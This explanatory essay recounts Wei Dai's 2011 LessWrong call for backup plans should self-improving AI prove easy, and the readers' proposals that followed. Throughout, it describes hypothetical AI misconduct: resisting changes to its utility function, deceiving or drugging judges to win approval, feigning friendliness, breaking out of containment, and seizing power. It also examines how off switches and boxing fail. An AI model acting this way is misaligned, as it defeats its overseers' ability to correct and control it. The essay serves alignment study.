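# Wei Dai's 2011 call for backup plans in case seed AI turns out to be easy

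## What problem did Wei Dai pose in 2011?

On 28 September 2011, Wei Dai published a short LessWrong post titled "Wanted: backup plans for 'seed AI turns out to be easy'". He asked what people worried about AI should do if a self-improving AI turned out to be much easier to build than the things they hoped would come before it.

Wei Dai is a computer engineer known outside this field for b-money, a 1998 proposal for electronic cash that anticipated Bitcoin. LessWrong is a community blogging site about reasoning and AI that grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Wei Dai had disagreed with the Institute's strategy for years. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he dates the start of the argument to 2004, when he suggested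 that the Institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and planning for the enhancement of human intelligence.

### The terms of the debate

The Institute's worry went back to the statistician I. J. Good. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that Good proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then spot further improvements, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. A seed AI is a program that could start this process by improving its own design, so that a modest first version could grow far more capable. FOOM was LessWrong slang for a very fast rise from that modest level to superintelligence. Readers there called the whole transition the Singularity, and a positive Singularity was one that went well for humanity.

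The debate usually assumed that a superintelligence's goals would take the form of a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and that the AI would try to achieve the highest possible score. Such a rule is dangerous when it is slightly wrong. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The programmers could not count on fixing the rule later, because an AI that maximises a fixed utility function has a reason to stop anyone from changing it. The change would lead to outcomes that score lower under its current function.

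A Friendly AI (FAI) is a superintelligent AI that reliably acts on human values, and an unfriendly AI (UFAI) is one that does not. Yudkowsky set a very high standard for FAI. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he said he wanted a FOOM in which the AI's values are guaranteed to survive a billion successive self-modifications.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what those values should be. He did not want programmers to list them, because he argued that human psychology has hundreds of drives and an AI that held ten moral rules would disregard everything the ten left out. Under CEV, the AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and it acts where those extrapolated wishes agree. His simplest illustration is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the sense that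 matters for CEV, Fred wants box B. A CEV program would have to do the same for everyone alive, on moral questions that most of them have never considered. Yudkowsky intended the starting program, which he called the "initial dynamic", mainly to find out what better program humanity would want in its place.

Two other routes to superintelligence start from human minds. Intelligence amplification (IA) raises human intelligence by biological, medical or technical means. An upload is a human mind run as software by emulating a scanned brain, and it could then be sped up or improved.

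### AI first, or smarter people first?

Earlier in 2011, Wei Dai had argued on LessWrong for pursuing intelligence amplification (IA) or uploads first. He reasoned that there must be some level of intelligence below which a team has a negligible chance of building a Friendly AI (FAI), and that humans seemed at best barely smart enough to build a superintelligent unfriendly AI (UFAI). Since an FAI is harder to build, it would be surprising if both required the same level of intelligence. Humans may well be close to smart enough to destroy themselves, he thought, but still some way from smart enough to build an FAI.

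He also suggested that the risk of accidentally building an unfriendly AI follows an inverted U as the builders' intelligence increases. The least capable builders can't produce anything dangerous and the most capable recognize the danger, but those in between can start the process without being able to control it. He proposed increasing the number of people at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann through cloning or embryo selection, or pursuing drugs, surgery or brain emulation, while trying to delay all significant AI work until the results matured. If intelligence amplification itself went wrong, he thought the survivors would be more likely to have a future at least partly shaped by human values. He offered these views as intuitions, since nobody had formal tools for weighing such questions.

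One commenter objected that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, which is how the same species invented the windmill and, much later, the space shuttle. The reply was that the claim made sense only within a century at most, because uploads or IA would probably arrive without any special push over a longer period.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2008) had argued for putting AI before human enhancement. If AI is far harder than enhancing people, enhanced people will arrive first and early work on FAI will have done no harm. But if building a new mind is easier than enlarging an existing one, as building a jumbo jet is easier than inflating a bird to that size, waiting for enhanced humans could be fatal. He thought holding back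 from FAI work would help in only a small range of cases and would be irrelevant or harmful in a large range. He did not claim much confidence that FAI was easier or safer than enhancement, and said he might switch jobs if a better technique appeared.

Wei Dai objected to the phrase "no harm done". He argued that if UFAI and IA are about equally difficult and FAI is much harder than either, work on FAI takes resources away from IA and makes it more likely that a UFAI comes first. A comment in the same discussion listed ways this could happen: competition spurs rivals, ideas and code leak to less careful teams, and the would-be FAI builders may produce a UFAI themselves. It is also awkward to campaign against AI while building one. The reply shows that Yudkowsky had left a harm out of his comparison, but not how large that harm is, and neither man had a way to measure it.

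A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* raised an objection to the case for IA: existing geniuses mostly do not work on FAI and have probably done more to advance UFAI. On the simplest model, a world with more geniuses would make faster progress on everything and reach the same end sooner. This does not refute the threshold argument, which concerns what people are able to do. But that argument also depends on a premise about what very intelligent people would choose to do, which Wei Dai supported mainly with the expectation that they would see the danger more clearly.

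### Why CEV made a bad backup

The September post considered the worst case for intelligence amplification, in which seed AI is much easier to achieve than amplification or brain emulation, and nobody can stop others from building it or delay them for long enough. Smarter humans would then arrive only after seed AI had been built. Some readers had concluded that work on Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition must continue anyway, because anyone who had a solution could rush to build their own seed AI or convince others to use the ideas.

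Wei Dai agreed that easy seed AI was a very real possibility but rejected CEV as the backup plan. CEV involves many hard philosophical and implementation problems, and easy seed AI would leave little time to solve them, so CEV would probably come too late.

Yudkowsky's own paper supports this. He observed that growing computing power steadily lowers how brilliant someone must be to wipe out humanity by blind trial and error, but helps "not at all" with FAI. The deadline can therefore move closer without the work getting any shorter. Much of that work remained. He described as ad hoc his measures of how unpredictable or self-contradictory a person's extrapolated wishes might be. He was unsure how to predict people in detail without the prediction itself becoming a person. He also allowed that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

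Yudkowsky expected little from trying to convince others to use the ideas. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said he had never had much hope of approaching some random project that was about to destroy the world and showing its staff results that would make their AI safe. The remaining option is to rush to build, which requires a finished solution.

One commenter doubted that the contingency was worth planning for, because people would most likely learn that seed AI is easy only after somebody had switched one on. The lack of warning is a fair objection to any plan that people would start only after the discovery, but a plan they had prepared in advance and could launch immediately could still work.

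### Could the programmers tinker for years?

Wei Dai had looked for anything Yudkowsky had written about the problems of implementing CEV and found a couple of sentences in the 2004 paper. Yudkowsky wrote there that a satisfactory initial dynamic "can be coded and tinkered with over years", and that it might improve itself in straightforward ways before rewriting itself entirely. Wei Dai said the passage made no sense to him and gave three reasons.

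Wei Dai pointed out that any other builder of general AI could offer the same assurance, so if years of tinkering make one project safe, they should make the others safe too. In context, the sentence is more about feasibility than safety. Yudkowsky was explaining that the programmers need not get the extrapolation exactly right at the first attempt, because they could use an adequate version to find a better one. For safety he relied on goals that stay fixed through self-modification, and on a rule against trusting any component until you see that it works better than you do. A careless rival lacks both safeguards, but the paper leaves out the technical side of FAI, so the theory that separated careful tinkering from careless tinkering still had to be worked out.

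Wei Dai also asked why the program would not FOOM while the programmers were tinkering with it. The paper does include safeguards. When the extrapolation grows too chaotic, a young FAI is supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down. The programmers may keep an off switch. They may also appoint a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or refuse it. But these safeguards respond to confusion about what people want or to a forecast that looks bad, not to a rise in the program's power. A program that was confidently mistaken and improving fast would pass the check for chaos, and an off switch works only while somebody can still reach it.

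Wei Dai's remaining objection, and the hardest to answer, was that an AI cannot begin to extrapolate anyone's volition until it is already more powerful than a human, so he could not see how the tinkering was supposed to work. Yudkowsky conceded much of this, saying that the task needs a generally intelligent AI and that an ordinary program would be hopeless at it. He also held that programmers have a duty not to tinker with a CEV once it is running, so they would have to make every adjustment before it starts extrapolating volition.

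Still, some extrapolations are easier than others. Anyone can work out that Fred wants box B, and programmers could in principle test a fairly weak AI on similar cases. But success would tell them little about what billions of people would want after long moral growth, which is the kind of question CEV is meant to answer.

No comment under the post answered these objections. The closest to a defence came from a commenter who was convinced that Yudkowsky knew there was no backup plan and was already working on the problem in the easiest way he could find.

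### What would count as a backup plan?

Wei Dai asked for a utility function that programmers could give to a seed AI to make an eventual positive Singularity more likely, even if it did not directly produce a Friendly AI. Readers had tried a similar exercise in *The Friendly AI Game*, a LessWrong thread in which some people proposed utility functions for a Friendly AI and others explained how each would end in disaster. As an example, Wei Dai suggested having the seed AI simulate many futures of the Earth, from which a team of people would choose. He agreed with a commenter called Nesov that an AI that only answered formal questions would not be enough.

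His request implies three tests. The function must be simple enough that programmers have a good chance of specifying it correctly. They must be able to finish it in a relatively short time, before someone else's seed AI makes their work irrelevant. It must also raise the probability of a positive Singularity, which a goal could easily fail to do even if it were simple and quick to specify.

A utility function is hard to make both simple and beneficial, because a short specification leaves out most of what people care about. Yudkowsky gave the same reason against lists of moral rules. Wei Dai suggested that the function need not contain human values if it leads to a situation in which somebody can work them out properly. Some of the difficulty remains, because an AI resists changes to whatever utility function it has. A temporary goal must therefore include its own ending, and the programmers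 have to specify that part correctly too.

An invented timeline shows why a plan fails if it is finished too late. Suppose CEV takes 25 years to complete and then gives a 90% chance of a good outcome, while a crude plan takes six years and gives 20%. If outsiders switch on the first seed AI in year 40, the CEV team will have finished fifteen years earlier. But if they switch it on in year 10, that AI will FOOM while CEV is still fifteen years from completion, and the team will never get its 90% chance. The last column of the table assumes a 30% chance that seed AI comes early.

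| Plan | Good outcome if seed AI comes in year 10 | Good outcome if it comes in year 40 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEV alone | 0% | 90% | 63% |
| Crude plan alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| CEV, with the crude plan in reserve | 20% | 90% | 69% |

On these numbers, the crude plan is a poor substitute for CEV, but having it as a backup adds six percentage points to the overall chance of success. To get that gain, the people holding the crude plan must recognise the early case in time to launch, and preparing it must not take too much from the main effort. If the diversion cut CEV's own chance of success from 90% to about 81%, the gain would disappear.

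## Could people choose the best of many simulated Earths?

Wei Dai describes his example of a backup plan in a few sentences of his post and gives much of the detail in replies to readers. The seed AI first goes through FOOM and takes over enough of the universe to supply the computing power. It then simulates the entire Earth many times, for several years or decades into the future. Each simulation uses a different random seed, a number from which a program generates its chance events, so the same starting world develops differently in every run. A team of people picks the best outcome, and the AI releases it into the real world.

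Under this plan, simulated people live through the years in question, and the team looks at what became of them. Nobody has to define a good future in code, and the AI does not have to extrapolate anyone's wishes, as it would under CEV.

Wei Dai thought many of the finished worlds would be incomprehensible or dangerous to observe directly, so he wanted the team to judge them mostly by the processes that led to them. A world that has been through a Singularity may contain minds far beyond the team's understanding, and some of what they produce could manipulate anyone who looks at it. The decades before the Singularity are easier to follow because they contain ordinary people who argue in human languages. The team could check whether those people tested their AI carefully or whether one faction ended the argument by force. This evidence is indirect, since careful people can still make a fatal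 mistake.

He also left open what "release" means. The AI might steer the real Earth along the path of the chosen run, or it might bring the simulated society itself into the real universe. His replies mostly suggest the second, because he talks about a government that falls apart after its release and about recreating the inhabitants of abandoned runs. He did not say what would happen to the people living on the real Earth.

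### What did Wei Dai add in the comments?

One commenter asked how many simulations the AI could run, and whether that would be enough for a good decision. Wei Dai replied that he was assuming an AI with the resources of everything it had taken over. If that still wasn't enough, the team could have the AI start another set of runs with a message inside them, such as "Last time you did X, and it didn't turn out well," so that people in later runs could learn from earlier failures. But the message would also reveal that somebody is watching. The inhabitants may then behave for the judges' benefit, and the team would learn less about how they would behave after release.

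Another commenter proposed a single simulation in which the stars blink out a message. The message would say that everyone is in a simulation and must give the Singularity Institute as many Manhattan Projects as it asks for, or face deletion or hell. The simulation could start several decades in the past, which would provide extra time that is valuable if seed AI is easy. But the threat would give one small institute enormous power, and the team would have no other run to compare it with.

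The commenter who had asked about numbers also worried that a run might look good for decades and fail after a century. Wei Dai considered a simulated world government that begins careful research on FAI but collapses a century after its release. He proposed letting the run continue until a positive Singularity has occurred inside it, and releasing it only then. The team would no longer have to guess whether a promising society would later fail, but it would have to recognise a positive Singularity, which is the kind of outcome he thought people could not safely inspect. An unfriendly AI inside a run would also have a strong reason to pretend to be friendly if it suspected that its release depended on the team.

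### Would the simulations be too slow?

A commenter in the thread objected that the AI could not simulate any future Earth containing itself or an AI of comparable intelligence, because it would have to run that AI faster than real time. If the AI kept improving for decades, it would even have to simulate its own smarter future self.

Another reader answered that an AI using 1% of its hardware could run 99 copies of itself. Each copy would run only at ordinary speed, however, and a set of copies is not a simulation of the whole world reacting to the AI. The objector then conceded a separate point, that they had partly confused simulation, which may simplify a process, with emulation, which reproduces it in full. People make simplified simulations of a world that includes themselves whenever they plan ahead. The objector's remaining claim was that no system can emulate itself, or anything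 containing itself, faster than real time.

Wolpert (2024) has since proved that claim in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, showing that a computer working out the complete state of its own universe at a future moment always finishes after that moment. If it finished in time, its memory would have to hold a full description of both itself and everything outside it, which would be longer than the memory. The proof covers only a computer that simulates its own universe, and Wolpert found no such barrier to simulating a different one.

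This result mostly does not apply to Wei Dai's plan. The simulated Earths could start from a date before anyone switched on the seed AI, and their histories would differ from the real one from then on. They could also run slowly, because the team would be using them to choose a society to release, not to forecast events before they happen. An AI that had already taken control could keep rivals from acting in the meantime. A 30-year history run at a tenth of natural speed would take 300 years, so the team would need some way to live that long or appoint successors, but the delay would not make the plan impossible. Very fast runs would be harder to supervise, because 30 years would pass in eleven days at a thousand times natural speed.

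Part of the speed objection still applies, as a concern about how much computation the simulations need. The objector pointed out that people inside many of the simulations would switch on their own AI, and called this a "simulation event horizon". It would happen often in the case Wei Dai was planning for, since seed AI would be easy in the simulated worlds too. Once such an AI improves itself, simulating it faithfully takes at least as much computation as the AI performs. The real AI could slow the run down or stop it there, but stopping would conflict with the rule that a run continues until its Singularity.

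Simulating even an Earth without a superintelligence could take a great deal of information and energy. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, estimated how much of each would be needed, as part of a test of whether our universe could be a simulation. At a resolution of about 10⁻³³ centimetres, close to the smallest length with a clear meaning in current physics, Vazza put the minimum at 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits and 3.0 × 10⁵⁹ ergs, roughly the lifetime output of 250 million Suns. A low-resolution Earth, still detailed enough to match observations of high-energy neutrinos, would need at least 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits and 4.3 × 10³⁵ ergs. The Sun emits that much energy in about two minutes, but Vazza also counted the power such a simulation would draw and concluded that even the coarsest version could not be run in a universe with our physics.

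The plan needs simulated people who think and act like real people, and they could do so even if the simulation modeled neutrinos incorrectly. The figures above would make the plan infeasible if it required a physically exact Earth, but a much coarser simulation might be feasible. Somebody would have to decide which details are safe to leave out.

### Could the team trust what it saw?

The same objector doubted that a seed AI could make that decision well. It might be much smarter than people and still be far less capable than the AI often assumed in LessWrong discussions, whose simplifications never affect the result. The objector thought simulations not much better than today's might be good enough for adjusting the weather a week or a few weeks at a time, since a small mistake would not destroy life on Earth, but not for choosing the future of the world.

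This problem is more serious if the AI steers the real Earth along the path of the chosen run. The simulation then has to be a correct forecast for decades, and small errors at the start can grow until the real history looks nothing like the simulated one. If the AI instead releases the simulated society itself, the simulation doesn't have to predict real history. The society only has to be a good one, made up of people whose minds work as human minds do. The team would still depend on the AI to show accurately what happened in the simulation.

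Wei Dai and the commenter also started from different assumptions about the AI. The commenter did not think it safe to let a seed AI improve itself far beyond human intelligence. Wei Dai's plan relies on that self-improvement, or FOOM, for the computing power and skill to build the simulations, so limiting the AI to make it safer would make the plan unworkable.

### What would happen to the people in the bad runs?

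Simulations detailed enough to be useful may have conscious inhabitants, a problem Yudkowsky had already encountered in CEV. One commenter asked what moral weight these people should have, especially in worlds much worse than ours.

Wei Dai suggested that humans monitor the simulations and stop those that are heading in a bad direction or show no promise of a positive Singularity. The AI would save the random seeds of the stopped simulations so that everyone in them could live again after a positive Singularity. This would limit the harm but not remove it, because the team cannot recognize a bad run until it has started to go wrong, and recreating people later does not undo what they have already suffered.

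A saved seed, together with the starting conditions and a record of any messages, lets the AI repeat a run exactly. But to get back to the moment when the team stopped the run, the AI would have to simulate the same history again, with the same suffering. Saving a complete snapshot of each run at that moment would avoid the repetition but take much more memory. With seven billion inhabitants in each, 300 simulated Earths would hold 2.1 trillion people at the start.

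### How good would the judges have to be?

One commenter argued that nobody would find intelligence and morality with random seeds, because both are improbable. But every run in this proposal begins with an Earth full of people who already have intelligence and values. Good outcomes could still be very rare. If seed AI is easy, the simulated Earths all start with the problem that made the backup plan necessary, and changing their chance events may not save many of them.

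Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of runs end well. The chance that 300 runs all end badly is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one good run is about 95%. On average, three runs will end well and 297 will end badly.

Now suppose the team correctly passes 90% of the good runs and mistakenly passes 5% of the bad ones. On average, it will pass 2.7 good runs and almost 15 bad ones, so only about 15% of the runs it passes will be good. Running 3,000 simulations would multiply both numbers by ten without changing that percentage. Cutting the mistaken passes from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to about 90%. With these numbers, the team's accuracy in judging runs limits the plan far more than the number of simulations does.

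If only one run in a million ends well, the AI needs about three million runs for the same 95% chance of a good one, which it can manage with more hardware. But if a run that the team passes is to have a 90% chance of being good, the team can mistakenly pass only about one bad run in ten million. No human institution has shown that it can judge the fate of whole civilisations with anything like that accuracy.

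Several teams could check each run. If three teams made their mistakes independently, each with the original error rates, a run that all three passed would be good about 98% of the time in the 1% case. In practice their mistakes would overlap, because a society that hides its faults well enough to fool one team will probably fool the next. The 300 runs may not be independent either. If nobody knows whether good outcomes are common or impossible from the chosen starting point, repeating it cannot provide the 95% assurance.

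### What would the programmers still have to define?

Wei Dai admitted that the plan was still quite complex as a utility function and that many things could go wrong. But he thought it was at least the kind of problem that a team of researchers and programmers could solve in time.

The programmers would have to tell the AI which physical system is the Earth, which date to start from and how closely a simulation must match the real Earth. They would have to identify the team members in a way that rules out replacing them with more agreeable copies. They would also have to say what the AI may do to everyone else while it gathers resources, what it must do to release a run, and when its control ends. These instructions would have to stay fixed while the AI rewrites itself, as would the instructions for CEV.

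If the AI scores higher when the team approves a run, it has a reason to persuade, deceive or drug the team. It also has a reason to search vast numbers of runs and shortlist the ones that look best to human inspectors. A safer rule would reward the AI for drawing runs at random, showing them honestly and carrying out whatever the team decides, including a decision to release nothing. To use this rule, the programmers would have to define honesty for a superintelligence.

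Of the three tests for a backup plan, the proposal does best on simplicity, though only compared with CEV. It needs definitions of a planet, a team and a fair choice instead of a theory of what humanity would want, but these definitions are hard to write exactly. It is uncertain whether programmers could finish them before someone else's seed AI arrives, and Wei Dai didn't estimate how long the work would take. On making a positive Singularity more likely, a 15% chance would be poor for a main plan, but an improvement if the alternative is someone else's unfriendly AI, with almost no chance of a good outcome. That comparison holds only if the bad runs the team fails to catch are no worse than extinction.

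## What other plans did readers propose, and how did they fare?

Wei Dai's 2011 post drew 64 comments. Several of the plans in them started from an idea that LessWrong readers had argued about in March 2011, an AI that is safe because it only answers questions. That idea was the top entry in *The Friendly AI Game*, which grew out of a London meet-up where somebody had suggested an AI whose goals concern only one small area. Another reader pointed out that this AI would probably convert the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area, and that finding such flaws would make a fun game.

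### Would an AI that only answers questions help?

The entry places the AI in a toy universe such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The AI's utility function rewards it for writing the answer to a formally stated question at a chosen spot on the grid. The programmers let the AI run for many steps, then stop it and read the answer.

The AI also gets a prior, or set of starting probabilities, under which the toy universe is all that exists. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI with the job of solving the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem about prime numbers, might turn the whole solar system into computers and kill the people who had asked. In theory, the prior removes that motive. By Bayes' rule, the AI's belief in an outside world after seeing some evidence is:

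P(outside | evidence) = P(evidence | outside) × P(outside) / P(evidence)

If P(outside) starts at zero, it stays at zero as long as P(evidence) is above zero. But a hardware fault could produce an event that the rules of the toy universe make impossible. The formula then divides zero by zero and no longer determines what the AI will believe. One reader suggested computing every cell twice and halting if the results disagree. Another worried that the AI might create helper programs that did not share its prior.

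Even with perfect containment, it was unclear how anyone would use the answers. An earlier LessWrong thought experiment had imagined a box as smart as a million Einsteins working together for a century on each question, but able to solve only precisely stated problems. The user supplies a program that scores possible answers, and the box finds the highest-scoring answer it can. For example, a user can ask for the ten parameter settings that best explain an experiment's data, but can't just ask the box to analyse the experiment.

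A user called cousin_it thought that asking the box a single question could come close to saving the world. cousin_it would ask for a fast method of solving SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. If no such method exists, the box should instead supply a small, fast program that finds short proofs of important theorems. A fast SAT method would have enormous practical value, because programmers can turn any problem with quickly checkable solutions into a SAT problem.

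Nesov replied that even a magical tool of this kind would not help save the world, though it could easily help destroy it. Cousin_it answered that people could use it to work out how proteins fold, model plasma containment and design new technology. Nesov agreed but considered these benefits short-term, because better technology also makes it easier to ruin things irrecoverably.

In *how much friendliness is enough*, another LessWrong discussion, readers compared two instructions: prove the Riemann hypothesis without leaving your box, or do whatever humanity's CEV wants. One commenter agreed that the first was probably easier to formalise. But an AI that stays in its box does nothing about somebody else's AI that tries to get out. Another commenter concluded that the goal was an agent people could trust to build the future by itself, not merely a non-lethal AI.

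A commenter on Wei Dai's post argued that Nesov was wrong because curing disease and creating stable institutions are technical problems just as much as nanotechnology is. The commenter also cited autistic savants and some people with frontal lobe damage as evidence that problem solving can exist without a working system of long-term goals. A critic in another discussion complained that Nesov's pessimism was unjustified. This critic argued that humanity can already lose everything, so a powerful tool adds little to the danger and could end pandemics and open up space.

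The institutions argument fails for an AI that needs its questions stated formally. A program can estimate the energy of a folded protein, but nobody knows how to write one that scores whether a government will stay decent for a century. An AI that could handle the informal request would have to understand what people want, so it would be much harder to specify. The critic's point about existing dangers is better, but the AI's answers would have to lead to a way to stop a rival from switching on a seed AI next month, and cures for disease would not do that.

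### Could the AI help to upload people first?

One commenter proposed using a contained problem solver to advance uploading, then uploading some good humans and letting them FOOM (rapidly improve themselves). This plan would still produce enhanced humans before superintelligent AI, as Wei Dai preferred, but would use a limited AI to get there sooner.

Wei Dai asked how quickly such an AI could deliver uploading, and whether that would be quick enough if others were writing seed AIs that could FOOM directly. He also thought that somebody might steal the AI or take it by force during the work. The commenter did not know how long it would take, but saw the question as a good reason to start formalising the necessary problems immediately. Protein folding could lead to nanotechnology and then brain scanning. Alternatively, the AI could infer the microscopic structure of a person's brain from known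 physics and enough outside observations, such as MRI scans or webcam videos.

Inferring a person's brain from videos is a neat formal problem, but a high score would not guarantee that the AI had found the right brain. Many different brains could produce the same footage, so the AI might return a convincing imitation of the person instead.

Another reader agreed with the plan up to the words "let them FOOM." People who rewrite their own minds could go wrong for the same reasons as a seed AI, so this reader wanted the uploads to research Friendliness and CEV without enhancing themselves, then give the result to the easy seed AI. If CEV needs 25 years of work, a team of uploads running at 100 times human speed would finish in three months. But by Wei Dai's threshold argument, unenhanced people may not be smart enough to build an FAI however fast they run.

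Another objection was that nobody has a test for whether a good person will stay good after uploading. The commenter who raised it could think of very few people who would not abuse the power, and noted that LessWrong readers disagreed about what a good utility function would contain.

Another reader proposed a cruder version, in which programmers would give the AI stopgap safety rules, including Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, check on it regularly and limit its growth. The AI would upload a few people and shut down. Those people would then safely make themselves far more intelligent in a short time ("FOOM") and upload everyone else. Readers objected that the law against letting humans come to harm through inaction has disastrous interpretations, and that Asimov wrote many stories about the laws failing. One reader defended the laws because most robots in the stories behaved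 well. But the failures often involved a robot more advanced than the others, so that record would be little reassurance with a seed AI.

### Would millions of AIs keep each other in check?

One commenter proposed making millions of nearly identical seed AIs, each with one person's utility function. The AIs would be superintelligent, so they could work out how to implement CEV themselves.

This plan assumes that programmers can specify what one person wants. A sceptic replied that individuals are more coherent than humanity as a whole but still not very coherent. The proposer admitted that the plan might be no easier than CEV, but thought it worth having if the hard part of CEV is combining people's wishes. Another reader wondered how complex it would be simply to point an AI at one person's brain at one moment and tell it to adopt that person's utility function.

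The proposer wanted millions of AIs, rather than two or ten, so that they would deter each other from attacking. The proposer assumed that attack is usually stronger than defence, so if there were only a few AIs, one might destroy the others in a first strike. With enough AIs, the survivors could punish any attacker, which would make cooperation the better choice. On this view a hundred AIs are better than ten, but one is also better than ten, because a single AI has nobody to fight. The proposer compared this to a world in which some country could hide its missile launches. If the weapons needed for a successful first strike cost 20% of world output, peace would require every country's economy to stay well below that size, unless one country produced nearly all of the world's output.

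Unlike humans, the AIs could also merge and combine their utility functions. The proposer thought that refusing to merge might be an early sign that an AI planned to attack, and cited cells and human tribes as precedents for merging.

Critics answered that the plan would fail if even one of the millions defected. People's extrapolated wishes are not necessarily nice, and an AI that represented Osama bin Laden might prefer destroying the planet to any deal it could get. The proposer doubted that bin Laden's religious beliefs would survive the extrapolation. A defector might also gain a decisive advantage by consuming resources in space that the others had agreed to leave alone. Humans protect common resources with penalties that outweigh the gains from abuse, but an AI's gains might be practically unlimited.

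The proposer asked how one AI could overtake millions that were all guarding against it. A critic replied that a million is only a constant factor, which self-reinforcing growth can outstrip. Suppose all the AIs start equal, but one defects and doubles its power every day while the rest double theirs every two days. The defector gains one doubling on the others every two days and needs about 20 to equal a million rivals combined, so it catches up in about 40 days. Against nine rivals, it would need just over six days. In this example, going from ten AIs to a million gives the others about 34 more days to notice and respond. That might be enough if cheating is easy to see, but the programmers would have to know this before launch.

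One critic argued that they would need to know much more, including how hard it is to send machines into space against the others' wishes and how self-improvement works among millions of near equals. Predicting all this, the critic said, would take a superintelligence. The critic instead proposed a single AI that models everyone's values, gives each person an equal slice of the universe and equal processing power, and allows trade between the slices. This would remove the danger of war, but the critic could not see how anyone would program the division and its rules without creating one AI with alien values.

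The proposer put the chance that the plan would work between 0.1% and 50%. Having many AIs would not by itself make it work. *What if there are lots of different AIs?* makes the general objection that a thousand AIs do not help if they all pursue slightly different weird ends.

### Why not give the AI one simple value?

Another commenter suggested building an AI that pursues one important value and sacrifices everything else. If people were unhappy with the result, the AI could modify them until they were happy. The usual example was orgasmium, a LessWrong term for matter arranged to experience as much pleasure as possible. The commenter thought a universe of orgasmium would be far worse than the best futures but much better than extinction. They also thought it would be considerably easier to program than CEV.

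Wei Dai had explored a related idea in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*. He imagined an alien with the values of a typical human, plus a desire to fill the universe with orgasmium that far outweighed the rest. If the alien gave these complex values to a superintelligent AI, the result would be a very simple universe. Humans might be in a similar position if most of their values are easy to satisfy and only a few keep growing in importance with a galaxy's worth of resources. An AI with just those few values could then deliver almost everything people want, and programmers might be able to code those values by hand.

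This works only if the values add together. Suppose friendship can contribute at most 1 point and pleasure 1,000. An AI that ignores friendship loses at most 1 point out of 1,001. But if the total is friendship multiplied by pleasure, a universe without friendship scores zero. Wei Dai recognised this and said the AI would also need any values that combine this way.

He thought the idea suited a different contingency from easy seed AI, one in which moral philosophy turns out to be easy and people can determine how orgasmium compares with both extinction and the best possible outcome. Until then, he expected it would be hard to find enough programmers willing to kill everyone for the sake of orgasmium.

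The comparison matters because launching such an AI gives up every better future. If extinction has a value of 0 and the best future a value of 1, a group with a 5% chance of the best future and a 95% chance of extinction should choose orgasmium only if orgasmium is worth more than 0.05. Readers in the thread did not agree on its value. One thought orgasmium sounded worse than extinction, and would rather have an AI that eliminated everything capable of experience, including itself.

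One reader proposed a milder minimum requirement that the AI kill no humans, with researchers screening its other goals and people voting on the rest. Even the ban on killing was hard to define, because readers would have to decide whether it allowed the AI to freeze people at the point of death and revive them later, or to destroy their brains by scanning them and then run the people as software.

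Another reader proposed giving the AI the simple goal of settling arguments. The AI would gain utility whenever two people both agreed that they agreed, and each further success on the same type of argument would earn half as much as the last. Any suggestion of violence would trigger a shutdown from outside. The proposer expected the AI to value human life, since every person is a possible source of disagreements. A critic feared that it would fill the universe with stupid arguing humans or exploit one argument forever. The halving rule largely prevents endless repetition, because the rewards 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never add up to more than 2. But it also gives the AI a reason to keep creating people with new things to argue about.

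### Could a near-human AI help to finish CEV?

A more cautious proposal was to let an AI become slightly more intelligent, stop it well short of superintelligence, and have it help with the remaining work on CEV. The programmers would closely manage its goals and planning, and "especially sane humans" would check all its philosophical output.

This plan can start without a complete theory of human values, but it needs a way to stop a self-improving program at the right level. That is difficult if seed AI is easy, because small changes may be enough to start a FOOM. The checking is also hard, because philosophers can't verify a claim about what people should value the way a computer verifies a formal proof line by line, and careful readers can all miss the same mistake.

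Players of *The Friendly AI Game* had suggested other ways to get help with Friendliness. One suggested having a computer model of a volunteer's mind rate short pieces of text for insight and print the 100,000 it rated highest. The volunteer and the Friendly AI team would discuss them, update the model and repeat. Another proposed temporary safety rules for an AI to follow while it searched for a definition of true Friendliness that a simulated human judge would approve. Readers objected that the AI might find an argument that manipulated the judge, or that the judge might forget something important.

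One commenter thought it was probably not very hard to make a sophisticated AI that would stay near human level until people agreed it was safe to continue. But the commenter expected "an idiot or a bad guy" to build something smarter eventually, and so preferred to spread information about avoiding catastrophic mistakes and finalise a Friendly goal system quickly. The near-human AI can shorten the work on CEV but cannot hold back rivals in the meantime.

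### Should somebody take control first?

One commenter argued that if FAI is hard and general AI is easy, the world needs a singleton, a single decision-maker powerful enough to prevent any rival from arising. A singleton need not be an AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom also uses the term for a world government. The commenter proposed using quantum computers or very advanced narrow AI, which is good at one kind of task, to solve problems in nanotechnology. This would give the group that did it technology that others could not easily copy, which it could use to begin taking over the world.

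The argument for a singleton is strong if seed AI really is easy. Inventors often make the same discovery independently, and persuading 99 groups to wait achieves little if the hundredth goes ahead. A careful group also loses time whenever it stops to check that it still has control. But the commenter's plan for taking power may be slower than building the seed AI it is meant to prevent, since nobody showed that narrow AI could solve nanotechnology first. Success would leave a few people with power over everyone else, and they would still have to build an FAI. A critic in *how much friendliness is enough* called taking over the world to make it safe "utterly foolish" and compared it to making war for peace.

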